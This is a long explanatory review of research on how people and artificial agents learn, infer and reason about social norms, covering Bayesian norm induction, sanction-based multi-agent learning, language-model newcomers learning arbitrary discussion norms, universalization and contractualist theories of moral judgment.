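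| What the newcomer sees | Probability if there is a rule | Probability if there is no rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone returns a tray | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Someone leaves a tray, and a colleague objects | 0.03 | 0.001 | 30 |
| Someone leaves a tray, and nobody reacts | 0.02 | 0.499 | 0.04 |

A probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Five people return their trays. Each return multiplies the odds by 1.9, which brings them to 2.75, a probability of 0.73. If a sixth person then leaves a tray and a colleague objects, the odds rise to about 83 and the probability to 0.99. If nobody reacts to the sixth person's tray, the probability falls back to 0.10, where it was before the five people returned theirs.

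These results depend heavily on what people would do without a rule. If the trolley for trays stands beside the exit, perhaps 90% would use it anyway. Five returned trays would then raise the probability that a rule exists only from 0.10 to 0.13. So the newcomer needs some idea of people's desires and habits before she can learn much about their norms from their behaviour.

The same calculation shows why prohibitions are hard to learn by watching. Suppose 99.9% of diners would stay off the tables if a rule forbade dancing on them, and 99.5% would stay off without one. After watching a hundred diners stay off the tables, the newcomer could raise her probability that the rule exists only from 0.10 to 0.14.

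The calculation also treats each diner as a separate piece of evidence, but five colleagues who leave together and copy whoever goes first provide less evidence than five people acting independently. A learner can also only find a rule that she has thought of. If she considers only "everyone returns trays" and "there is no rule", she will never discover that only staff, not visitors, have to return theirs.

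### Agents that assume shared rules

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) builds this kind of reasoning into simulated agents. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests but mostly follow a shared set of norms, though it doesn't know what those norms are. When another agent passes up something it would want, the observer can attribute this to a norm.

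Several agents play a Markov game, in which their actions at each step change the state of the world and each agent receives its own reward. The agents gather apples, which grow back faster when other apples are nearby and more slowly when the river is dirty. Some areas belong to particular agents, and each agent has one of three roles: cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian".

Norms are either prohibitions or obligations. One prohibition forbids entering a square that contains apples on someone else's territory. One obligation requires a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted, and another requires farmers to pay cleaners in apples. The researchers generated 68 candidate norms by varying conditions and numbers like these.

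The learner judges a candidate norm by working out how an agent would plan if it followed that norm and comparing this with what the agent did. The model makes the probability of each action proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action. Suppose that, without a norm, Q is 2 for taking an apple on someone else's land and 1 for walking past. The probability of walking past is then e/(e + e²), or 27%. If a norm against taking the apple deducts 4 from the value of doing so, that probability rises to 95%. Walking past is therefore 3.5 times more likely under the norm, so the learner counts the forgone apple as evidence for the norm. Malle and colleagues had said in 2019 that no current algorithm could use a forgone benefit as evidence.

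The learner updates its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one. It could not track all the possible combinations of 68 norms, which number about 3 × 10²⁰.

In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps. It learned most of the norms, whereas methods that learn by trial and error need millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian agents, because they started with a list of possible norms and an accurate model of their world, and could see everything the other agents did.

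The exception was the farmers' obligation to pay cleaners, to which the learner assigned an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers had to chase cleaners to pay them, and often failed. The learner could not distinguish these failed attempts from the absence of a norm, so it tended to infer that there was none.

The learner also believed in many norms that weren't there. By the end it had found 83% of the five real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, which works out at roughly four correct norms among thirteen. More observation made this worse, since the figure had been 47% a quarter of the way through. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found two causes:

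- Some rules held by accident. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner concluded that moving then was forbidden.
- Some rules overlapped. An obligation to clean at 30% pollution makes it look as though there is another at 40%, and a learner that assesses each norm separately cannot use the first to explain away the second.

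A second experiment compared groups whose experienced members followed the five norms with groups whose members followed none. With the norms, agents collected more apples in total and few fields dried up. This measures how useful those norms were in that environment, but because the researchers chose the norms, it doesn't show that learners will find useful ones.

In the third experiment, newcomers who knew no norms replaced agents that died. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps, but obligations tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps. One reason is that a young cleaner could learn its duties only from the one other cleaner. Another is that agents reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow and often gave up long tasks halfway, so others had less to learn from.

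Although obeyed prohibitions usually leave nothing to see, these agents walk past apples they would obviously like to eat, so an observer who knows their desires can see their restraint. A prohibition on something nobody wants to do would remain just as hard to learn.

In the last experiment, three learners began without any norms. They tried out norms they considered possible, took one another's trials as evidence, and converged on a shared set, which included many silly rules. No one imposed sanctions, because the researchers had given every agent a preference for complying with whatever norms it believed in.

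That assumption is also the model's main limitation as an account of people. The agents comply with any norm they are confident exists, even a pointless or harmful one, whereas people also consider whether a rule is fair and whether it makes sense to follow it now. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge this and note that sanctions could be added to the model as both evidence for a norm and a reason to follow it.

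### Learning rewards instead of rules

A more common approach to learning from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour sensible. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. If people at the beach keep standing behind one another, the algorithm assigns a high value to standing behind someone.

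This may be enough to copy what people do, but it doesn't identify why they do it. Malle and colleagues point out that the method cannot distinguish actions that benefit the individual from actions that benefit the community without additions to it. It also mixes up norms that apply to different people. An observer of a classroom would see many pupils raise their hands before speaking and one adult never do so, and would infer that the teacher keeps breaking the rule. In the beach example, a robot that had learned to value standing behind people might join a queue when it had nothing to buy.

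The Bayesian agents also infer the reasons for behaviour, but they estimate each agent's own rewards separately from the rules all the agents share. They treat behaviour as evidence of a rule when several agents have it in common and an agent's own desires cannot explain it.

A robot could use ordinary reinforcement learning to try things and adjust when people object, but few people would want it to learn what not to say at a funeral by trial and error. Researchers can let it practise in a simulation, but then they have to build the norms into the simulation.

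In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents can also develop norms together. Some of this work avoids the question of obligation. For example, *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies* (Vouros, 2015) treats norms as agreed conventions, such as when to schedule a joint task. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, focus on disapproval instead. Their agents can "zap" others within range to punish them. Every agent can see a record of all zaps, much as people hear about misconduct through gossip.

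Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a program that labels behaviour as approved or disapproved. The agent also receives an incentive to punish behaviour that the classifier predicts the group would disapprove of. If a few agents punish the same act early on, others learn to expect that punishment and join in, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. In two collective action problems, groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding and increased their returns. But because a norm can start by chance, a group may not settle on the best one available.

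Because praise is scarce, the model counts it as approval whenever an agent could have zapped another and didn't. On a motorway, this would mean treating every moment that a driver is within earshot and doesn't honk as approval of the driving around her. This gives the classifier plenty of examples, but people can stay silent for many reasons other than approval. In many of the countries surveyed on responses to norm breaches, people favoured doing nothing, so a classifier trained there would count many disapproved acts as approved.

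Methods that learn only rewards or habits also give up an advantage of written rules, which people can check and correct. Partly for this reason, Malle and colleagues recommend a hybrid, in which designers supply a starting set of norms and the agent then revises it. Their 2020 proposal describes a "Norm-Learning Game" for this revision, in which a robot nursing assistant would propose actions in a text or virtual-reality scene and people from the hospital would correct it. They might tell it that it has mistaken the place or missed a norm, or that one norm matters more than another. The robot could break prohibitions in the game without harming anyone, and so learn about rules that it would rarely see anyone break on a ward. Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the full method.

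### A newcomer in a debate

Language models learn many human norms from their training text, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned a norm from a group or had already learned it in training. *Reading the Room* deals with this by using arbitrary norms. Three models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two are copies of GPT-5 Nano that are given the norm and follow it. The third, the small model Gemma 3 4B, is a newcomer that isn't given the norm.

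The researchers used 48 norms, 38 of which they adapted from a test of how well models follow instructions. These include adding a check mark and using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten involve invented words, such as saying "plok" in place of "therefore". When the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others answer only "No response." and withhold their reasoning. The newcomer benefits from learning the norm because the others' reasoning improves its own answers. But the sanction does not show what the newcomer did wrong, which is also often true when people respond with silence or avoidance.

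Each run covered 50 questions. The newcomer only observed at first, then took part more and more often. When it had only a record of the last ten discussions, it largely failed to follow the norms and answered correctly less than 30% of the time. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem.

The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate step that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

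- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match past conversations between the established members.
- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then applies the description.
- Contrastive compares the members' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each member believes the norm to be.

These helped a great deal, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, with norms followed about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit depended on the model that ran it, with rates of 63% for Gemma 4 31B, 12% for GPT-5 Nano and 6% for Qwen3 8B. The type of norm mattered as well:

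| What the norm required | How often messages followed it |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Inserting an invented word, or starting or ending with one | About 45% |
| Using a word at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Replacing a word with an invented one | 30% |
| Using a word an exact number of times | 17% |

These averages are approximate. The paper's text gives 79% for the check-mark norm, but a table gives 54.5%, and the table includes norms that aren't among the 48.

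More elaborate social reasoning hardly helped. In a smaller test on six norms, the Theory of Mind module followed the norms 20.0% of the time. Adding estimates of what the members thought about the newcomer, or of how confident everyone was, raised this to at most 21.1%.

Part of the improvement from adding the modules may come from a hint that there was a rule to find. The prompts for three of the modules mentioned norms or criteria that the members followed, and two of those prompts suggested looking for symbols or required words. The newcomer with only a memory was instructed to restart the discussion if others stopped engaging, but its instructions didn't mention a hidden norm. Newcomers in real life usually get no such hint, so suspecting a rule is arguably part of normative competence.

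### Norms mixed with other people's habits

A harder test added individual members' habits, which nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, while members also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module classified all four as compulsory. It also assigned purposes to them, such as marking paragraphs with the lightning bolt and secondary points with the star.

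Over-imitation is the copying of actions that serve no purpose. In these experiments, newcomers that followed the norm more often also tended to copy more purposeless habits, and many copied these habits more often than they followed the norm. A more accurate description of the norm did not reliably reduce the copying. The two modules that used evidence of sanctions copied somewhat less than the others.

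The result for the other two is hardly surprising, since they were given only conversations among members in good standing, and Direct Edit was instructed to match the patterns in those conversations. Without examples of sanctions, a learner has little basis for distinguishing a norm from a widespread habit.

The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules did have such evidence, but it may not have been very informative. A newcomer's early messages contain neither the lightning bolt nor the star, so both features distinguish rejected messages from accepted ones. Once the module adds all four features, the members respond, and that response fits the mistaken rule as well as the true one. The newcomer could test which rule is right by sending four messages, each leaving out a different feature. Only the message without the lightning bolt would get no response. The paper suggests that future systems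 should ask whether a response would have been rejected without a particular feature.

The researchers also tested habits that, when copied, left less room for the answer. They capped messages at 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the cap, and gave members habits such as opening with a sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. Correct answers and norm-following both fell sharply with nearly every module and model. For Gemma 4 31B, the best model for running the modules, both fell by more than half.

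The researchers conclude that the models kept copying despite the penalty. The fall was steepest for the models that had copied most before, which indirectly supports this conclusion. If a sonnet takes up most of a message's 200 words, there may not be enough room for the answer or the norm. A fall in norm-following therefore doesn't mean the model had stopped recognising the norm.

The newcomer was a very small model, but that probably doesn't fully explain its failure. The modules handled most of the norm inference, some of them ran on larger models, and Claude Sonnet also failed with memory alone. Size did matter, since Gemma 4 31B averaged 69% across modules, compared with about 35% for the two others whose averages the paper reports. None of these three is among the largest current models, which might do considerably better. The results therefore show that several models lacked this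 ability in October 2026, but they don't support the paper's broader suggestion that scale is not the solution.

The other objection is that rules about text format are a poor substitute for social norms. A model that fails to use "true" exactly twice may know the rule but count badly. Even Gemma 4 31B scored only 28% on rules with exact numbers. Other differences have little to do with counting or social understanding. When the norm was to begin messages with "gramblix", Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit did so 62% of the time, but when the word was "zorbax", it did so only 1.6% of the time. Researchers could separate learning a norm from carrying it out by comparing these rates with those of a newcomer told the rule directly.

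This objection applies less to the over-imitation result. A model that inserts an unnecessary star can insert symbols but has not learned which ones the group enforces, and it could make the same mistake with greetings or clothes.

### Whether children copy more selectively

*Reading the Room* contrasts the models with children, who also copy pointless actions. According to the paper, children do so because they infer that the actions are norms, and they copy less when the actions have another explanation or when copying is costly. On cost, it cites a 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues in which preschoolers took material costs into account and copied selectively.

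Over-imitation is well established. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* recounts that Horner and Whiten first observed it in children aged three and four who had to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children copied steps that visibly did nothing, while chimpanzees skipped them. Later studies found the same tendency in adults and in different cultures.

Psychologists disagree about why children overimitate. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* describes one explanation, causal confusion, in which children wrongly believe that the extra steps are necessary. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* discusses another, affiliation, in which children want to belong to a group and be like the person demonstrating. Norm learning is therefore one of several explanations, and *Reading the Room* states it with more confidence than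 the evidence allows.

Causal confusion alone is a poor explanation for why people copy irrelevant actions, because people should become less confused as they grow up, yet the copying increases with age. Adults copy irrelevant actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects and found that the older ones copied more. The older children also copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video, so the social setting makes some difference.

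The evidence that people copy selectively is mixed. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* describes children as highly selective imitators who adjust their copying to whether they are learning a practical skill or a convention. But *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of over-imitation in both children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment. That result fits a tendency to copy everything first and drop the useless parts later, and social explanations cannot easily account for it.

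Both findings could be right if copying has two stages. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied helpful and unhelpful people equally at first, then began to prefer the helpful ones once they realised there was more than one way to do the task. On this account, children start out no more selective than the language models and become selective when they discover an alternative. The models had little chance to discover one as long as they kept adding every feature to every message.

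## Working out a norm from its purpose

Copying others works only if they have already faced the same situation. When a new kind of fishing hook goes on sale, or a customer wants to skip the queue to replace a dropped spoon, there may be nobody to copy and no rule that clearly applies. People still readily say whether using the hook or skipping the queue would be acceptable, perhaps by reasoning about what a rule is for or what everyone affected could accept. A program that reasoned this way might handle exceptions that nobody wrote down, such as letting an ambulance into Hart's park despite the ban on vehicles.

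### "What if everyone felt free to do that?"

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) describes one such method, universalization, in which a person imagines what would happen if everyone felt free to do the act. The better the imagined outcome, the more acceptable the act.

Because of the words "felt free", the method depends on how many people would do the act if they thought it was allowed. Levine and colleagues call these people interested parties. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but dentistry isn't wrong, because everyone already feels free to become a dentist and few people want to.

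Universalization makes its most distinctive predictions about threshold problems, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In the main example, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. One or two people could use it without any harm, but if more than seven did, the fish would die out by the end of the summer. One of the holidaymakers, John, wants to use the hook. The model gives the probability that someone will judge this acceptable:

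P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here *n* is the number of interested parties and U(*n*) is everyone's total welfare if *n* people use the hook. The number τ sets how strongly welfare affects the judgment, and β sets a general leaning, with negative values favouring approval.

Suppose each person catches 10 fish over the summer with an ordinary hook and 15 with the new one, but only 4 if the fish die out. If τ is 0.02 and β is −1, the predictions are:

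| | Only John wants the hook | All 20 want it |
|---|---|---|
| Total catch if nobody uses it | 200 | 200 |
| Total catch if everyone who wants it uses it | 205 | 80 |
| Approval if people universalize | 75% | 20% |
| Approval if people consider only what John's act will cause | 75% | 75% |

The last row is the same in both columns because the other 19 have decided not to use the hook, even if they would like to. John's hook would be the only one in the lake, and it would do no harm.

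### What people said about the lake

In the experiment, 76% of participants approved of John using the hook when nobody else wanted it, but only 44% approved when everyone did. In both cases, John knew that none of the others would use it, and the community had no rule against it. So neither the effects of his act nor an existing rule explains the difference.

Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a norm. To test this, Levine and colleagues wrote two versions in which everyone else declined the hook because they were committed to traditional methods. In one version, too many hooks would destroy the fish, and 51% of participants approved. In the other, any number of hooks was harmless, and 93% approved. A model based only on how many people held back would have predicted the same approval in both.

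Another experiment examined whose welfare people consider. John now runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would increase his profits. If everyone used the oil, the fish would die out, but his business would not suffer. Approval still fell from 71% to 42% when all the fishermen wanted the oil too. Participants were evidently considering everyone who used the lake, not just whether John's behaviour would defeat his own aims if others copied it.

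But many people do not reason this way. When participants judged the hook for six different numbers of interested parties, 55% approved every time and 18% disapproved every time. The other 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell mostly where the number became high enough for the fish to suffer. Children aged four to eleven heard similar stories about taking stones from a path. They were more likely to approve if they first heard the version in which few people wanted to take stones than if they first heard the one in which many did, but 79% of the children who judged both versions gave the same answer twice.

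The experiments also excluded many participants, including half of those in the study with six numbers, for failing control questions. Some of these questions checked whether participants believed that nobody else would use the hook. The results therefore show that, among people who accept an unusual premise, a sizeable minority universalize in cases designed to reveal it, but not how often people do so in daily life.

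A program would also have to decide which rule to universalize. If John uses the hook, he might be following the rule "everyone may use the hook" or "everyone named John may use the hook". The second rule would do no harm at a lake with one John. His name is obviously irrelevant to people, but Levine and colleagues leave open how people know this.

### When people may skip a queue

Most people know the rule for queueing, so the puzzle is how they recognise its exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) analysed the judgments of 301 people about 25 reasons for skipping a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. The reasons included needing a new soup spoon after dropping one and wanting to buy a soda while eating lunch.

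A simple rule might let people skip the queue if they don't want the main service. That would let the first customer ask for a spoon and make the second wait for his soda. But it would also turn away a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, and the rule did not explain the pattern of answers.

Participants also rated how skipping the queue would affect the first, middle and last person in it, everyone in the queue combined, and the person who skipped. They estimated how often each situation arises, and how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation skipped the queue. Their answers to this last question, which asks them to universalize, had the strongest relationship with their verdicts. The benefit to the person who skipped had no clear effect.

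Awad and colleagues then built a three-layer model in which the facts of the scenario affect the evaluations, and the evaluations affect the verdict. The location can also affect the verdict directly, to represent snap judgments. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), summarising a later version of the work, report that their best model predicted 78.7% of individual yes-or-no answers. XGBoost, a general-purpose learning program, did equally well but took longer to train.

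The published error rates imply that a program that always gave the more common answer would have been right about 58% of the time. The model clearly does better, but if it was tested on answers about the same 25 reasons for skipping the queue that it was trained on, a table of how people usually judge each reason might do well too. A stronger test of reasoning from purpose would use reasons that were not in its training data.

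Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, calculated the effect of everyone breaking the rule rather than asking people to estimate it. Participants watched a video game in which eight characters queued to collect water and one left the queue to get it sooner. Forty-nine people rated how acceptable that character's behaviour was in each of 39 maps.

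For every map, a program simulated all eight characters leaving the queue. Each took the shortest route to the water, treating the others as obstacles, and the program compared their total time with that of an orderly queue. Everyone could leave the queue without trouble when there was plenty of open water, but they blocked one another when a single narrow path led to a well. On one map with such a path, a character who slipped into it reduced the group's total time and delayed others only slightly. Participants still judged this wrong, which is what we would expect if they were imagining everyone doing it.

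The full model combined this measure of universalizability with four measures of what the character's act actually caused:

- the total time saved
- the number of places that others lost
- the amount of time that others lost
- the change in the gap between the first and last to finish.

The model's predictions had a correlation of .89 with the average ratings. The correlation fell to .84 without universalizability and to .83 without the number of places lost, so both universalization and the direct effects on others mattered. When Kwon and colleagues analysed participants separately, universalizability helped predict the judgments of 64% of them.

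They fitted five measures to 39 average ratings and did not test the result on new maps, so the correlation of .89 may be somewhat inflated. The weights are hard to interpret. In the full model, a wider gap between first and last raises the predicted acceptability of leaving the queue, probably because the measures overlap. Still, the program can calculate universalizability for a new map without human ratings, which a table of past judgments could not do.

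### What each person could have had

Universalization compares worlds in which different numbers of people act. *A Theory of Injunctive Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2021) instead compares an outcome with the other possible outcomes. People are dissatisfied with an outcome if another would have given them more, and the most appropriate outcome is the one with the least total dissatisfaction.

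In a simple version, we add up how far each person falls short of every outcome that would have been better for her. Suppose Ann and Ben share a piano for ten hours a week and can choose among three timetables:

| Hours for Ann and Ben | Ann's dissatisfaction | Ben's dissatisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 and 9 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 0 | 12 |

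The equal timetable is the most appropriate. But if the third timetable becomes impossible, giving Ann nine hours leaves Ben four short, and sharing equally leaves Ann four short, so the two remaining timetables are equally appropriate. Whether a timetable is appropriate therefore depends on which others are possible, which may be why people accept an unequal division in one situation and resent it in another.

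Many people would still prefer the equal timetable when only two timetables are available. The theory can give the same result if the first few hours of practice are worth more than later ones, because it compares how much people value each outcome, not the number of hours. But then a modeller has to find out how much Ann and Ben value each hour before predicting what they will consider fair.

Juan-Bartroli's *On Injunctive Norms* uses universalization to calculate how appropriate an act is, without relying on anyone's expectations, preferences or actual behaviour. Bicchieri, by contrast, holds that a norm consists of people's expectations and preferences. If Juan-Bartroli's method worked for every norm, a modeller could work out what a group considers appropriate without observing the group.

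### Agreements that nobody has time to negotiate

Contractualism is a family of moral theories in which acting rightly means following rules that everyone affected could agree to. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, turns this into a theory of how people think. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate until they reached an agreement that benefited them all. This is rarely practical, so people use shortcuts that usually lead to a similar result with less effort.

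To describe the ideal, they use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of what each person gains compared with having no agreement. In their example, two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The aim that a modeller chooses makes a large difference:

| Aim | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total value | 0 tokens ($0) | 10 tokens ($20) |
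| Least total dissatisfaction | 3 tokens ($3) | 7 tokens ($14) |
| Largest product of gains | 5 tokens ($5) | 5 tokens ($10) |

The middle row applies the simple method from the piano example to all eleven ways of dividing the tokens. Levine, Chater and colleagues think that most people would consider five tokens each fairer than giving all ten to the second person. That seems likely, but it doesn't settle whether they would prefer five each to three and seven. A modeller can know that a norm should benefit everyone without knowing which of these divisions it requires.

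People can save effort by imagining what others would agree to, or recalling what people agreed to in the past, instead of holding a discussion. They can also settle on a general standard, such as "wait your turn" or "do what helps people most", instead of negotiating every case. On this view, following a rule approximates reaching an agreement but takes less effort. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this research, treats universalization as another way of working out what everyone could agree to.

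Approximations sometimes fail, so people have to judge when a case deserves more thought. Suppose the queueing rule gives the wrong answer in 2% of cases, while thinking a case through always gives the right answer but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1. If a mistake causes a loss of 10, following the rule loses 0.2 on average, so thinking isn't worthwhile. If a mistake causes a loss of 500, because a diabetic customer might collapse, following the rule loses 10 on average, and thinking is well worth the effort.

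*Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) found some support for this in two moral dilemmas. The higher the stakes, the more often people used a more effortful method instead of following a general rule. The results for language models were mixed. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) objects that mental capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use, partly because decisions made without such reasoning persist.

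The calculation also assumes that people know how serious a mistake would be. Someone has to notice that a customer is ill before she can decide that his case deserves more thought. In the *NormAct* tests, a language model often failed to act on the facts that mattered until a person pointed them out. A better method of reasoning would not have helped if it began only after the model had noticed those facts.

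The theory is still some way from a complete program. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a step towards a probabilistic model of it. Tenenbaum, Goodman and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems use similar shortcuts to approximate the agreements people would reach.

### The colour of mourning

Some norms have a purpose that many rules would serve equally well. People traditionally mourn in black in much of Europe and in white in parts of Asia. Wearing either colour can show that mourners share a family's grief, as long as they all know which one to wear.

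None of the methods above can determine the colour, because universal black and universal white produce the same welfare, the same dissatisfaction and the same gains from agreement. Levine and colleagues discuss a similar case, driving on the left or right, and say it makes little sense there to ask what would happen if everyone did it. These methods also cannot predict the content of silly rules.

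Defenders of the approach have two replies. The first is that Levine and colleagues never claimed universalization was the only way people make moral judgments, and accept that people also follow rules they already know. The second is that Levine, Chater and colleagues include past agreements among their shortcuts, and note that precedent can affect how people bargain. If a village has always mourned in white, its people can expect to agree on white again, since a change would cause confusion. This gives a visitor a good reason to wear white, but she has to learn the custom before she can reason this way.

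The purpose of a funeral dress code is more helpful once a guest knows that the colour is white. Suppose a doctor comes straight from the hospital in blue scrubs. If everyone with such a good excuse came as they were, many people would still wear white, and nobody would doubt the doctor's respect for the family. But if everyone who looked better in red felt free to wear it, the custom would soon disappear. Universalizing, or asking what would happen if everyone did the same, therefore separates an acceptable exception from an unacceptable one, although it could not have supplied the rule that guests wear white.

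Even this depends on what the villagers think the rule is for. If they believe that any colour but white offends the dead, the doctor's scrubs may be as bad as a red dress. Levine, Chater and colleagues concede that their theory does not explain why people condemn some acts that harm nobody, such as eating certain foods. An outsider who assumed that such a rule had a sensible social purpose could easily excuse the breaches its followers mind most.

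### Whose interests count

Each of these methods also requires someone to decide whose interests count, and how much. Suppose the 20 people at the lake would each gain 5 from using a new engine oil, but 15 villagers downstream would each lose 8. If everyone's interests count equally, universal use would produce a gain of 100 and a loss of 120, so the oil fails the universalization test. If the villagers' interests count half as much, the loss is only 60, and the oil passes. Two societies that agree on the facts and reason in the same way could therefore arrive at opposite norms because they weigh the villagers' interests differently.

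People disagree about such weights. *Moral Universalism*, which draws on surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries, reports large differences within and between countries in how universalist people are. These differences almost entirely reflect moral views about how to treat different types of relationships. A modeller therefore cannot assume everyone counts equally, or that one set of weights describes a whole country.

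A further problem with bargaining is that people with better alternatives can demand more. Suppose an employer and a worker can produce 100 together, but without an agreement the employer would still make 60 and the worker nothing. The product of their gains from agreeing is largest when the worker gets 20 and the employer 80. Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that many people object to exploitation even when the worker is better off than with no job.

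The theory has more difficulty with those who cannot bargain at all. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that it cannot easily explain people's moral judgments about animals or future generations, and that its proponents understate how many such judgments there are. He also thinks they underestimate how much rival theories based on rules or consequences can explain.

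Levine, Chater and colleagues don't claim that agreement explains every moral judgment, which answers some of these worries. They also suggest that people may apply standards that began as bargains far beyond the people who made them. For example, neighbours who agree not to harm one another might come to think that nobody should harm anyone, including strangers with nothing to offer in return. This could explain why people believe the powerless have rights, but it does not predict whether a society will extend the standard to foreigners or animals. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues use the commentaries on their article to revise the theory and clarify its limits.

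There is better evidence that people in different societies share the method of reasoning. *How universal is universalization?* used a video game to study how 2,652 people in 20 countries judged rule-breaking. Universalization played an important part in these judgments in every country, though its strength varied. This supports using the same procedure in models of different societies, but it does not show that people consider the same interests when they reason this way.

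A modeller would have to measure those interests separately, by asking people how much weight they give to the welfare of strangers, relatives or animals, or by observing what they give up for each group. This could still save work, because one set of weights might help predict judgments about many new situations.

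## Predicting what is appropriate without stating rules

Most everyday behaviour involves no written rule and no reasoning about what would happen if everyone did the same. In an example from the philosopher Peter Railton, Martha stays overnight with her friend Kim. She helps herself to breakfast from Kim's fridge, but when she looks for something to read in bed, it does not occur to her to open Kim's diaries. She would have to think harder if she were stranded in Tokyo and didn't know how an old acquaintance there would react to an unexpected phone call.

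In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) use this example to support the general claim that people mostly act appropriately by completing a familiar pattern, much as a language model continues a text, and seldom consult a rule.

### Alice, an apple and a banana

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, set out a revised version of the theory. They treat a person called Alice as an actor who plays the part of Alice. She has a prediction model, *p*, which continues a text with whatever is likely to come next, and a memory that stores past experiences as sentences. She also has a "global workspace", a temporary text that holds whatever bears on the present decision. She decides as follows:

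1. A description of what she observes enters the workspace: she sees an apple and a banana on the table.
2. She retrieves the memories most similar to this, such as that she is hungry and likes apples.
3. She may put further questions to *p*, such as how long it is until her next meal, and add the answers to the workspace.
4. She asks *p* what Alice does next, and does what it predicts.
5. She stores the whole episode in memory.

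In symbols, step 4 is a ~ p(· | φ(z)), where *z* is the content of the workspace, φ turns it into a question, and ~ means that the action *a* is drawn at random with the probabilities that *p* gives.

Alice will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would deter her more strongly, and she would recall it whenever she saw an apple. If the table held an apple and a plate, she wouldn't need a memory to keep her from eating the plate, because *p* already reflects what plates are for.

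This procedure represents Alice's liking for apples as another sentence in the workspace and assigns no value to apples. In contrast, game-theoretic models of norms require the modeller to supply payoffs.

The questions in step 3 can form a fixed series, which Leibo and colleagues call a decision logic. The one they consider most important comes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. In it, Alice asks what sort of situation she is in, what sort of person she is, and what someone like her would do there. In another decision logic, she lists her options, works out their consequences and picks the best. Leibo and colleagues regard this calculation as a practice people learn where others demand it, such as when a manager has to defend a decision with a cost-benefit analysis.

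### Explicit and implicit norms

Explicit norms are those people can state as rules, such as laws or proverbs, while implicit norms are those they cannot state precisely, even though they agree about particular cases. For example, most people can tell when someone is standing too close in conversation, but few could give the correct distance.

In the model, a newly learned explicit norm is a sentence in memory that affects behaviour only when the person retrieves it. Implicit norms are stored in the weights of *p*, the numbers that training adjusts. Repetition gradually turns a rule into a habit by moving the norm from memory into the weights.

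People can behave well while distracted because following an implicit norm takes only a short chain of intermediate thoughts. Following an explicit norm may take a long chain, which a second task interrupts. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla in which people under mental load kept their moral judgments but no longer showed signs of rationalising them.

However, the definitions conflate whether people can state a norm with whether they follow it automatically. Leibo and colleagues give lowering one's voice indoors as an example of an automatic norm, yet anyone can put that norm into words.

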